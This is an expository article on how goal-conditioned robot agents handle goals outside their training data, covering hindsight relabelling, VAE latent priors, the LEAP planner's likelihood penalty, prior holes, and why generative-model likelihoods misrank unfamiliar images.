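# Keeping the goals given to goal-conditioned agents within the training data

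## Goal inputs, the data manifold, and who searches for goals outside it

A goal-conditioned agent is a machine-learning system that takes its objective as an input. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system improves its behaviour by trial and error against a numerical reward, the reward defines a single task. A goal-conditioned agent accepts a new goal each time it runs, often a picture of the desired state or a short vector representing such a picture. The agent has practised only some goals, but the input format lets a user or a program supply others, and the agent's behaviour is hard to predict when a goal is unlike any in training. Engineers have therefore tried to keep goals close to the training data by measuring how likely a goal is, replacing it with a more plausible one, estimating whether the agent can reach it, or choosing only goals for which the data contain evidence.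 How well these methods work depends a good deal on where the goal came from.

The example here is a delivery robot in an office building. It has a camera, and its goal is a photograph of the view from its destination.

### Policies, values and relabelled goals

A goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, takes the current state $s$ and a goal $g$ and outputs an action $a$ meant to bring $g$ about. For the robot, $s$ is the present camera image, $g$ is the photograph and $a$ is a command to the wheels. Most methods also train a goal-conditioned value function, a learned estimate of how well, or how soon, the policy will reach $g$ from $s$. In the version that Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021) use in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*, every action earns a reward of −1 until the policy arrives, and the value is the expected sum

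$$V^\pi(s,g)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,g)\Big], \qquad s_0=s,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. The size of $V$ is then a discounted count of steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal 20 steps away has a value of about −18, and a goal that the policy never reaches should have −100. A close relative, $Q(s,a,g)$, scores one particular first action. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, use a variant that predicts how far from the goal the policy will still be after $t$ steps, and they attach a warning to it: the predictions are reasonable only for goals that resemble the states of training.

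The training method determines which states an agent learns to reach as goals. A robot that begins by wandering at random almost never reaches its assigned goal, so nearly all of its experience carries the same reward and teaches it very little. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual remedy, hindsight relabelling. After each run, the algorithm stores every transition with its original goal and again with a substitute goal, for which it recomputes the reward. In the simplest version, the substitute is the state in which the run ended. If the robot set out for the kitchen and ended in the copy room, the relabelled run is a successful example of going to the copy room. The substitution is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the building responds. It requires an "off-policy" learning algorithm, one that can learn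 from actions the current policy would not have chosen.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a string of $n$ bits in which each action flips one bit and the reward stays at −1 until the string matches a target. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to $n = 13$ without relabelling, but up to $n = 50$ with it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes that the method assumes a binary reward for each goal and a known function that maps each state to the one goal it achieves. The substitute goals are places where the agent has been. Under the common "future" strategy, which takes them from later in the same run, they are places the agent went on to reach, so this training supplies no example of a goal inside a wall.

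*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) uses images as goals because anything the robot can observe can then serve as a goal, and a user can specify one without programming. Images also carry detail that words leave out. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, gives the example of the instruction "open the fridge door", which does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. The robot can work towards subgoals, intermediate goals on the way to the final one, given as images that show the desired near future from each camera. A second model generates those images at run time, so some current systems use generated goals instead of photographs of real places.

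Two images of nearly the same scene can differ in most of their pixels, so the distance between images is a poor measure of the distance between states. Nair and colleagues therefore compress both the current image and the goal into short latent vectors, which the policy takes as input.

### The data manifold and the variational autoencoder

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions, and nearly all of that space is visual noise. Drawing pixel values at random would practically never produce a picture of a corridor. The robot's camera images vary in far fewer ways, such as where the robot stands, which way it faces, the light, the doors and the people nearby. They therefore lie near a lower-dimensional set within the space of all images, called the data manifold. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and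 colleagues (2024) survey the evidence for such structure, including studies that estimate the intrinsic dimension of common image datasets to be orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. They also treat the exact manifold as an idealisation, since real data may only concentrate around one, or may have a dimension that changes from place to place.

In practice, the support of the training distribution means the region to which it gives non-negligible probability, and someone has to choose the threshold. The strict definition of support, the smallest closed set that has probability 1, is of little use for filtering goals because a model that adds Gaussian noise gives every image positive density, which makes its support the whole space. An off-manifold goal is one far from every state or goal seen in training.

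Nobody can write the manifold down, so engineers learn an approximation, and in much of this literature the tool is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. It consists, as Kingma and Welling (2019) explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, of two coupled networks. The encoder $q(z \mid s)$ takes an image and outputs a mean and a variance, which define a small Gaussian cloud of latent codes $z$. The decoder $p(s \mid z)$ turns a code back into an image. A fixed distribution over codes, the latent prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, completes the model. Training maximises

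$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid s)}\big[\log p(s\mid z)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

over the dataset. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it charges the encoder for clouds that stray from the prior. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the terms as competing: without the second, the model would shrink to an ordinary autoencoder, with no pressure on the codes to fill the prior evenly. A conditional VAE also takes a context, such as the robot's current view, so that it can propose goals suited to the present situation.

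A goal can be set by drawing a code from the prior, which should decode to a plausible view of the building, and the density $p(z)$ gives an easily computed score of how familiar a goal is. Both uses depend on the codes matching the prior, which they do only approximately. Nair and colleagues found that their encodings did not quite follow the standard Gaussian, so they fitted a new Gaussian to them. They also note that the encoder gives arbitrary codes to parts of the world it never trained on. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that a plain autoencoder does not mark out the manifold, even if it reconstructs the data perfectly. Codes that no training image occupies can decode to images off the manifold, and some off-manifold images can pass through the encoder and decoder unchanged. The VAE's second term is meant to reduce the first problem but does not specifically address the second.

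### Five properties of a goal

A picture given to a robot as a goal may show an impossible state, such as the robot halfway inside a wall. A goal is valid if it corresponds to a possible state. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) classes invalid goals as permanently infeasible, since no policy can reach them from any state.

A valid goal may still lie outside the support of the training data. For example, the top floor of the building exists, but the robot never went there in training. The robot may still be able to reach it, because neural networks generalise, and Andrychowicz and colleagues hope for this when they write of achieving goals never observed in training. But the training data contain no evidence about whether it can.

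A goal can be well inside the support of the training data and still be unreachable. The robot recorded thousands of images in the store room, so an image of that room is a valid goal within the support, but the robot can't reach it now because somebody locked the door this morning. In the method of Nair and colleagues, the robot practises on goals sampled from the VAE prior. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) objects that this assumes every state in the dataset is reachable at any time. Zhao and colleagues built a small grid game to study such cases. The agent collects a sword and a shield and can drop neither, so once it holds the sword, it can never reach the states without the sword, even though they are still real states of the game.

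A goal is reachable if some policy can reach it, whereas competence requires that the agent's own policy reach it reliably. For example, a careful human operator could steer the robot through a heavy fire door at the end of the corridor, but the robot's own policy fails nine times in ten. Published definitions tend to conflate reachability and competence. Zhao and colleagues define the $\tau$-feasibility of a target as the probability that a given policy gets from the present state to the target within $\tau$ steps, and they call the target feasible if that probability is above zero. By this definition, a goal is feasible even if the policy reaches it only once in ten thousand attempts, which is too unreliable for practical use. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes specifying an intermediate target from reaching it, for robots steered by subgoal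 images.

Finally, an agent may interpret a goal differently from what its sender intended. A photograph of the kitchen with a red mug on the counter could mean "go to the kitchen", "stop at exactly this spot", or "see that there is a mug here". A policy that only matches the whole picture has no basis for choosing among these readings. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by letting the user state which variables count, so that one achieved state can serve as a training example for many goals.

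Some of these properties imply others. If the policy is competent at a goal, the goal must be reachable, and a reachable goal must be valid. A goal in the support is also valid if the data are genuine recordings. Otherwise, a goal can have one property without another, and even complete evidence about the first four cannot determine whether it has the fifth.

The four main kinds of defence test different items on this list.

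| Defence | What it computes | Property it tests | A bad goal that can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Probability of the goal under a model of the data | Support, and validity by way of it | The locked store room |
| Projection | The nearest image that a generative model can produce | None; it tries to impose validity | A clear picture of the wrong room |
| Reachability classifier | Chance of arriving from the present state, often within a time limit | Reachability; also competence, if its training data come from the same policy | An unfamiliar image that it misjudges |
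| Conservative selection | A choice among recorded states, or a value lowered where data are missing | Support, and some evidence of competence | The store room, if the records predate the lock |

Unlike the others, projection changes the goal without assessing it. The picture of the robot inside the wall becomes a picture of the robot on one side of the wall, and the sender may have cared which side. The closest thing to a test of intent is the classifier in *GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024). It takes the current image, a subgoal image and a written instruction, and estimates whether moving from the first image to the second makes progress on the instruction. Its negative training examples pair images with the wrong instruction, pair the current image with the wrong subgoal, or reverse the order of the two images. The classifier can catch a subgoal that belongs to another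 task, but it can't account for anything the instruction leaves out. It also trains without any record of the robot's actions, so it doesn't directly measure competence.

### Where bad goals come from

The mildest source of goals outside the training data is error, where nobody is searching for such goals. A user attaches the wrong photograph, or a generator draws something impossible. Such mistakes are common in current robotics. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) reports that video models steered by language can produce futures in which objects disappear or teleport. *PILOT* (2026) describes a planner for robot arms that takes its subgoals from a video model, and acknowledges that some are unreachable or badly timed. A separate model predicts the effect of motor commands and judges what the robot can do. Hatch and colleagues give a rough idea of how much such errors hurt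 performance. They combined their classifier with training that makes the policy less sensitive to visual artefacts in generated images, and performance rose by 27% in relative terms in simulation and by 23% on a physical robot. Because these errors arise without regard to the policy's weaknesses, the main concern is how often they occur, and a filter that catches 99 in 100 removes most of the problem.

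A planner that maximises a learned value exerts more pressure. Chane-Sane and colleagues look for a subgoal $s_g$ halfway between the present state and the final goal by minimising

$$C(s_g)=\max\big(|V(s,s_g)|,\;|V(s_g,g)|\big),$$

the longer of the two legs. Let the kitchen be 80 steps away along the corridor and ignore discounting. The honest midpoint costs 40. Suppose that the value network, which never trained on such an image, puts the robot-in-the-wall picture at 25 steps from here and 25 from the kitchen. Its cost is 25, and the planner prefers it to every real place on the route. Chane-Sane and colleagues give this as the reason against naive minimisation: the result may be an impossible robot pose, an unrealistic image, or another of what they call "adversarial states", close by the network's estimate and unreachable in practice. Nobody intends harm here. The search goes wherever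 the estimate is most favourable, and an estimate can be favourable because it is wrong. More room makes this worse, and with three subgoals of 64 by 64 pixels the planner of Nasiriany and colleagues would face over 10,000 dimensions, in which direct optimisation over images gave invalid subgoals.

An adaptive adversary is the hardest to defend against because it knows the defence and optimises against the agent and the defence together. Attackers used this approach against Defense-GAN, a method that projects the inputs of image classifiers onto a generator's outputs. The adversary deliberately searches for the filter's mistakes, while the planner exploits them only where they happen to coincide with a high score.

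### The problem in symbols

All of this fits one expression. Somebody or something chooses

$$g^{*}=\arg\max_{g}\; J(g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(g)\ge\kappa,$$

where $J$ is a learned score, $c$ is a learned filter and $\kappa$ is the threshold for passing. For the planner above, $J = -C$. A method that adds a likelihood penalty to the score has softened the constraint without changing the problem much, and projection amounts to a filter that lets through only what the generator can produce.

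A learned $J$ can be written as $J(g)=J_{\text{true}}(g)+e(g)$, where $e$ is the error. For a goal picked without reference to $J$, the average size of $e$ matters most. Maximisation selects for large positive $e$, so a network with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong about the goal the search returns. An exact $J$ would need no filter for reachability, since the goal in the wall and the locked store room would score −100 like every other goal the robot can't reach. An exact $c$ would confine the search to acceptable goals, where training has a chance of keeping $e$ small. The error could still be large there, because the robot may know both the store room and the corridor without ever having travelled from one to the other with the door shut. When $J$ and $c$ are both learned, the search can fail if $J$ is too high at even one goal that $c$ wrongly passes.

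Suppose a filter wrongly accepts one invalid goal in a thousand. A user who sends one invalid picture gets past it with probability 0.001. A planner that scores 10,000 invalid candidates will find about ten that pass, if the errors are independent, and will then choose the one with the highest $J$. Independence may be an optimistic assumption. Nasiriany and colleagues reuse the VAE's encoder inside the policy and the value function, which speeds up learning, but an image with a misleading code would then probably cause errors in both the filter and the score.

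Tightening $\kappa$ also has a drawback. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent that wrongly rejects good targets may turn to riskier ones. They also observe that a learned evaluator can be as wrong about feasibility as the planner it checks. More training of the same kind is not a simple fix, because hindsight relabelling covers only targets that the agent has experienced. Their remedy is to train the evaluator on the generator's own proposals as well, including impossible ones. This is sensible for a faulty generator, whose future mistakes should resemble its past ones, but an adaptive adversary's goals need not resemble its earlier ones. Its $J$ is its own measure of harm, such as the time the robot spends blocking a fire exit. It may know $J$ exactly, and it can keep changing $g$ until the filter accepts a kind of goal that was in no training set.

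## LEAP: penalising subgoals that are unlikely under a latent prior

Goal-conditioned policies tend to handle nearby goals well and distant ones badly. For example, a policy that heads straight for a goal behind a wall gets stuck at the wall. LEAP (Latent Embeddings for Abstracted Planning), a planner by Nasiriany and colleagues, addresses this by searching for a chain of subgoals, each close enough for the policy to reach from the one before. Because the search could settle on images that no camera would ever record, LEAP also penalises subgoals that are unlikely under a VAE's latent prior. This penalty is simple enough that we can calculate when it will fail.

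### Predicting how far short the policy will fall

LEAP uses a kind of value function that Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Temporal Difference Models*. A temporal difference model, or TDM, takes the number of remaining steps $\tau$ as an extra input. Its training target is

$$Q(s,a,g,\tau)=\mathbb{E}\Big[-D(s',g)\,\mathbb{1}[\tau=0]+\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g,\tau-1)\,\mathbb{1}[\tau\neq 0]\Big],$$

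where $s'$ is the next state and $D$ is a distance. If time runs out after this action, the target is minus the distance from $s'$ to the goal. Otherwise it is the best estimate available from $s'$ with one step fewer. Training carries the distance at the deadline back through the earlier steps, so $Q$ comes to estimate how far from the goal the agent will be when its time is up. A value of −0.5 means that it will end half a unit short. As Pong and colleagues point out, a discounted sum of distances has no such reading in units of distance.

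LEAP relabels both the goal and the deadline of a recorded step, so one step can serve as a training example for any combination of the two. Of the training goals, 20% are the original ones, 40% are states drawn at random from past experience, and 40% are states from later in the same run. All of them are real observations.

The value $V(s,g,t)$ is $Q$ evaluated at the action that the policy would take. For $K$ subgoals, Nasiriany and colleagues collect the values of all the legs of the journey in a "feasibility vector":

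$$\vec V=\big[\,V(s,g_1,t_1),\;V(g_1,g_2,t_2),\;\dots,\;V(g_K,g,t_{K+1})\,\big].$$

Each entry is the negative of the predicted miss on one leg, so a perfect plan has all zeros. LEAP minimises the largest miss (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), much as Chane-Sane and colleagues minimise the longer of two legs. Minimising the sum worked less well in a direct comparison, probably because the sum can be small even when one leg is infeasible.

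The task designer specifies the distance $D$. In the navigation task it is the distance between the agent's true position and the target position, so training uses coordinates from the simulator even though the policy sees only images.

### The loss and the search

LEAP doesn't search over images directly. It searches over latent codes $z_1,\dots,z_K$ and minimises

$$\mathcal L(z_{1:K})=\big\|\vec V(s,\psi(z_1),\dots,\psi(z_K),g)\big\|_\infty-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(z_k).$$

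Here $\psi(z)$ is the decoder's mean output for the code $z$. The value function scores this image, and the policy receives it as its goal. The prior $p$ is a standard Gaussian, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The search uses the cross-entropy method, which needs no gradients. In the two image-based tasks, each code has 16 numbers, so a plan with three subgoals has 48. The planner draws 1,000 plans from a standard Gaussian in 48 dimensions, computes the loss for each, and fits a new Gaussian to the best 5%, treating the 48 numbers as independent. It then draws 1,000 more plans from the new Gaussian and repeats the process, for a total of 15 iterations and 15,000 plans. The policy pursues the first subgoal for its allotted steps, and then the planner searches again with one fewer subgoal.

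The first round samples from the prior, so the search starts among likely codes for any value of $\lambda$. It can move away from them only as the fitted Gaussian shifts over later rounds.

### Tasks and results

Nasiriany and colleagues chose test cases in which the direct route fails. In 2D Navigation, a round agent of radius 0.5 starts inside a U-shaped wall in a room 8 units square and must reach a point just below the wall. In Push and Reach, a simulated robot arm must push a puck to a target and then move its hand somewhere else. In Ant Navigation, a four-legged robot must walk around a long wall, and the planner uses the robot's joint angles, velocities and position instead of images.

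| | 2D Navigation | Push and Reach | Ant Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 100 steps | 100 steps | 600 steps |
| Subgoals | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Numbers in a plan | 48 | 48 | 88 |
| Best $\lambda$ in the authors' tests | 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.1 |
| $\lambda$ listed as the setting used | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The ant's longer plans needed a heavier search, with 10,000 samples in each of 50 iterations.

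The most informative baseline is the same 25-step policy without the planner. It did poorly on the image tasks, and adding three subgoals made it much better. The other baselines included a TDM trained for the full 100 steps, hindsight experience replay, the imagined-goals method of Nair and colleagues, and PETS, a model-based planner that was given the true state instead of images. LEAP beat all of them on both image tasks. In Push and Reach it brought the puck to within 10 cm of the target on average after 400,000 steps of experience, whereas the next best method, the 100-step TDM, needed five times as many. In Ant Navigation only LEAP got the robot to the goal. With several of the other methods, including the hierarchical HIRO, the robot never tried to go round the wall.

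These results depend on good generative models. For each image task, Nasiriany and colleagues trained several VAEs and kept those with the lowest loss. They trained the ant's VAE on a prepared dataset that placed the robot at valid positions in the maze, always with the same orientation and joint angles, so they supplied much of the information about which states are valid. The experiments don't show how LEAP would perform with a poor VAE.

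### Planning over pixels

To test what the latent space contributes, Nasiriany and colleagues reran 2D Navigation with a planner that chose the pixels of the subgoal images directly. For three colour images of 48 by 48 pixels, it had to choose 20,736 numbers instead of 48 latent ones. Performance collapsed, and the planner chose images far outside the set of valid states. Nasiriany and colleagues say these images may still have had high value under the feasibility loss, and they conclude that the planner was exploiting the value function.

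The training makes this explanation likely, since the value network had only received real observations as goals. But the only published evidence is the images and the poor performance, and planning in pixels both removes the restriction to plausible images and makes the search space more than 400 times larger. A search that failed because it had to cover 20,736 dimensions would also return noise, though its loss would be high. Comparing the two planners' losses with the true outcomes would show which explanation is right.

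The LEAP paper also compared the cross-entropy method with four gradient-based optimisers. The cross-entropy method found plans with a lower loss, and those plans also performed better when the policy carried them out. If the low losses had come mainly from errors in the value function, better optimisation should have made the real outcomes worse. The latent space and the penalty therefore seem to have been enough to prevent the planner from exploiting those errors on this task and at this strength of search.

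### The penalty as a price

The pixel experiment removes the latent space, so it can't show how much the penalty adds. To test that, the authors varied $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the likelihood of the chosen codes rose and their value fell, and performance was best at an intermediate setting. They name 0.01 as the best setting for 2D Navigation, but their list of settings gives 0.1 for the same task. The paper doesn't explain this tenfold difference, which matters because performance depends on $\lambda$.

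For a standard Gaussian, $-\log p(z)$ equals $\tfrac12\|z\|^2$ plus a constant. The length $\|z\|$ of a typical 16-number code is about 4, the square root of 16. Moving one subgoal from length 4 to length 8 therefore adds

$$\lambda\cdot\tfrac12\,(8^2-4^2)=24\lambda$$

to the loss. That is a very large departure, since only about one Gaussian code in nine million is so long. At $\lambda=0.01$ it costs 0.24, and at $\lambda=0.1$ it costs 2.4. The value function measures distance, so these prices are distances too. In a room 8 units wide, 0.24 is about half the agent's radius and 2.4 is nearly a third of the room.

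Suppose the worst leg of the best plan through real places misses by 1 unit, while a meaningless image with a code of length 8 leads the value network to predict a worst miss of only 0.3. The image then appears to improve the plan by 0.7. At $\lambda=0.01$, going from a code of length 4 to one of length 8 adds only 0.24 to the penalty, so the planner accepts the image. At $\lambda=0.1$, the same change adds 2.4, so the planner keeps the real plan. A smaller increase in length adds less, and going from length 4 to length 5 at $\lambda=0.01$ adds only 0.045.

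A false subgoal can reduce the norm of the feasibility vector by no more than the norm for the best real plan, because the norm can't be negative. If that plan's norm is 0.1, a false subgoal can't offset a penalty of even 0.24. The penalty is weakest when every real plan looks bad, for example when the final goal is out of reach, and whoever supplies the final goal can create that situation on purpose. LEAP also doesn't check the final goal, because the penalty sums over only the $K$ subgoals and the last leg takes $g$ as given. The penalty therefore doesn't stop an adversary who can send the agent a goal image.

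In Push and Reach, performance was best with penalty weights anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.01, a hundredfold range. This suggests that the penalty had little effect there, and that most of the protection came from the decoder and from starting the search at the prior.

The planner could instead use a hard threshold, such as rejecting every code longer than 6. This would exclude about 3 in 1,000 codes drawn from the prior, and the planner could not choose a subgoal of length 8, however large the gain in value. The limit holds however wrong the value function is, which is a real advantage against a strong search. However, it also rejects places that are unusual but real, which a soft penalty lets the planner use when the benefit is large enough. Inside the limit, a threshold does not penalise unlikely codes.

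LEAP's penalty has a less obvious advantage over the threshold when much of the code is unused. An image in 2D Navigation depends only on the agent's two coordinates, but the code has 16 numbers. Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, argue that a VAE near its optimum uses as few dimensions as it needs, fills the rest with noise, and trains the decoder to ignore them. If two numbers carry the position, a planner under the threshold can set the other fourteen to zero and move those two out until the code's length is 6. Fewer than one Gaussian code in 60 million has those two numbers so far from zero, but the code still passes the threshold. Under LEAP's penalty, zeroing the unused numbers also lowers the loss, but moving the other two further out still raises it by as much as before.

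### Does a likely code give a valid image?

The penalty and the threshold both depend on the assumption that likely codes decode to valid images. Nasiriany and colleagues state that as long as the codes have high likelihood under the prior, the images "will remain inside the manifold of valid states". To support their choice of model, they cite Dai and Wipf's result that a VAE with a Gaussian prior can always recover the true manifold.

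The theorem is narrower than that. Dai and Wipf show that, at the global optimum and as the decoder's noise variance shrinks to zero, the decoder perfectly reconstructs every image on the manifold from any code that the encoder would produce for it. This concerns codes from the encoder. It doesn't cover every code to which the prior gives high density, and Dai and Wipf go on to say that the two will probably differ. Averaged over the data, the encoder's codes follow a distribution known as the aggregate posterior,

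$$q(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[q(z\mid x)\big],$$

which, they warn, is unlikely to be the standard Gaussian. Codes drawn from the prior will then decode to something other than the data distribution. LEAP's VAEs also fell short of the theorem's conditions. For Push and Reach and for the ant, training used a plain squared error, which Dai and Wipf treat as fixing the noise variance near 1 and name as a likely cause of blurred samples.

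The navigation task itself also fails to meet another condition. Dai and Wipf assume a manifold that can be flattened smoothly and reversibly into ordinary space, and they acknowledge that some real data have a different shape. A floor with a wall in the middle is an example. If the agent travels once around the wall and the image at each point is encoded, the codes form a closed loop. Multiplying every code by a factor that falls gradually from 1 to 0 shrinks the loop to the origin, and the decoded images change smoothly from a circuit of the wall to a single picture. If all these images showed valid positions, a loop around the wall could be shrunk to a point without crossing the wall, which is impossible. So at least one of the scaled codes decodes to an invalid image, such as an agent inside the wall or a blur between two places.

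Shrinking a code also makes it more likely under the Gaussian prior, so the invalid code has a higher likelihood than the code of the real image it came from. This holds for any $\lambda$ and any VAE with a continuous encoder and decoder that reconstructs the circuit accurately. The penalty therefore favours the invalid code, and a threshold loose enough to admit the real images admits the invalid one too. Only the value function can then keep the planner away from it. Nasiriany and colleagues found that their value function generally represented the wall as impassable, which may be why this problem did little harm in their tests.

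Generative modelling researchers call the wider mismatch the prior hole problem. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes the holes as regions with high density under the prior but very low density under the aggregate posterior, which therefore almost never come up in training. *Taming VAEs* (2018) explains that the training objective leaves the decoder "completely unconstrained" where the encoder puts almost no codes.

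*A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors* (Aneja, Schwing and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of the size of the effect. It uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. On small pictures of celebrities' faces, a VAE sampling from its Gaussian prior scored 48.12, a figure taken from earlier work with the same type of network. Reconstructions, which use codes from the encoder, scored 36.01. The 12-point difference is roughly how much FID worsens when codes are drawn from the wrong distribution, and the remaining 36 points reflect the limits of the decoder. A learned prior lowered the score to 39.00, closing about three quarters of the gap.

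The problem has persisted. In *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary VAE and then fit a better prior to its codes. This lowered FID from 48.73 to 35.90 on the same kind of face images, and from 108.6 to 76.43 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Since the second stage only changes where the codes come from, gains of this size mean that many codes that are likely under the plain Gaussian decode badly.

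*Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) reports that ordinary VAEs for text don't have holes until engineers apply remedies for posterior collapse, the failure in which the encoder's output matches the prior whatever the input. But a collapsed code carries no information about the scene, so a planner couldn't use it to choose subgoals. The planner needs codes that distinguish one place from another, and those are harder to fit to a fixed Gaussian.

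FID may also understate the danger to a planner, because it measures the average quality of unselected samples, while a single hole that the value function overrates could be enough to mislead the planner.

The learned priors suggest an improvement to LEAP. Aneja and colleagues train a classifier $D(z)$ to tell the encoder's codes from codes drawn from the prior. If it is accurate, the ratio

$$r(z)=\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}\approx\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

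is close to zero in a hole. Replacing $\log p(z)$ in the penalty by $\log p(z)+\log r(z)$ would then charge the planner for entering holes as well as for leaving the prior. The classifier trains on samples from the prior, so it should learn about the larger holes. Yet $r$ is one more learned function, reliable only where the classifier had samples, and the planner would now search for its errors too.

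### Latent planners since LEAP

Some newer planners have dropped the likelihood term. The 2026 system LeWorldModel plans with a world model, a network that predicts the next latent code from the current one and an action. According to Jang and Ryoo's *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026), the planner uses the cross-entropy method to find the action sequence whose predicted final code is nearest to the goal's code. It scores sequences by this distance alone, with no $\lambda\log p(z)$ term. It uses a Gaussian only in training, when a regulariser pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

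A planner that searches over actions also has less need for a penalty, because its codes come from a model's predictions, starting from a real image, whereas LEAP can propose any code as a subgoal. The main concern is then keeping those predictions accurate. Jang and Ryoo improve the score by measuring distance only along the latent directions that the model can predict well, because the regulariser fills the uninformative directions with noise. In the harder of their two settings, this raised success by up to 54.7 percentage points on navigation tasks, with little or no gain on the other tasks.

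The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) scores plans with a learned estimate of the remaining cost, and it too has no likelihood term. It limits each action to a fixed number of standard deviations of the demonstrated actions, to keep predictions within the support of the world model. This hard threshold applies to actions instead of goals, and it didn't stop the planner from exploiting the world model's errors. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, the planner chose grasps that missed the cube because the world model predicted that they would attach it to the arm. Sommer and Schilling collected the failed attempts, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another, though they report that retraining reduced the exploitation but didn't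 end it.

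## Generative models that give unfamiliar images high likelihood

LEAP's penalty scores the latent code of a subgoal. A simpler filter would score the goal image itself, using a generative model fitted to all the robot's photographs, and reject any goal with a low likelihood. The idea dates to at least 1994, when Christopher Bishop published a paper on validating neural networks. It works only if unfamiliar images get lower likelihoods than familiar ones, but in 2018 several research groups found that unfamiliar images often got higher likelihoods.

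### House numbers scored by a model of photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained generative models on one set of images and measured the likelihood of another. Most of their analysis uses Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a code with as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Its log-likelihood is

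$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the density of the code under a standard Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. A flow gives the exact likelihood, whereas a VAE gives only a bound, so a loose bound can't explain an odd result from a flow.

One experiment trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of dogs, horses, trucks and similar subjects, and then measured the likelihood the model gave to SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. The scores are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher likelihood.

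| Images scored by Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| A uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap between the two test sets comes to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the density of a house number is higher by a factor of about $2^{3300}$. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted, not just a few outliers. Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothes, likewise gave higher likelihood to the handwritten digits of MNIST (1.833 bits per pixel, against 2.958 for Fashion-MNIST). A PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a VAE also gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihood on both pairs of datasets.

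The effect runs in only one direction. Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood, as it should. A likelihood filter might therefore catch a cluttered photograph given to a robot trained only in bare corridors, but miss a bare one given to a robot trained in cluttered spaces. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports the same effect for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and finds it strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones.

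### Proposed causes

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term. The density of the code was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be for unfamiliar images, but the volume term was higher by enough to outweigh that difference. They then trained a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood, so the volume term can't be the whole cause.

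For this constant-volume model they offer an explanation based on variance. Suppose that two datasets have the same mean image $x_0$. Expanding the log-likelihood to second order around $x_0$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big[H\,(\Sigma_{\text{SVHN}}-\Sigma_{\text{CIFAR}})\big],$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $\log p$ at $x_0$ and each $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix. With a Gaussian over codes, the relevant entries of $H$ are negative, because the density falls away from its peak. SVHN also varies less than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels, with summed variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1. Both factors are negative, so the difference is positive whatever weights the network has learned. House numbers get a higher likelihood because they lie closer to the average photograph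 than most photographs do. The explanation correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey will raise its likelihood. It is a crude approximation, though, and the derivation doesn't cover ordinary Glow.

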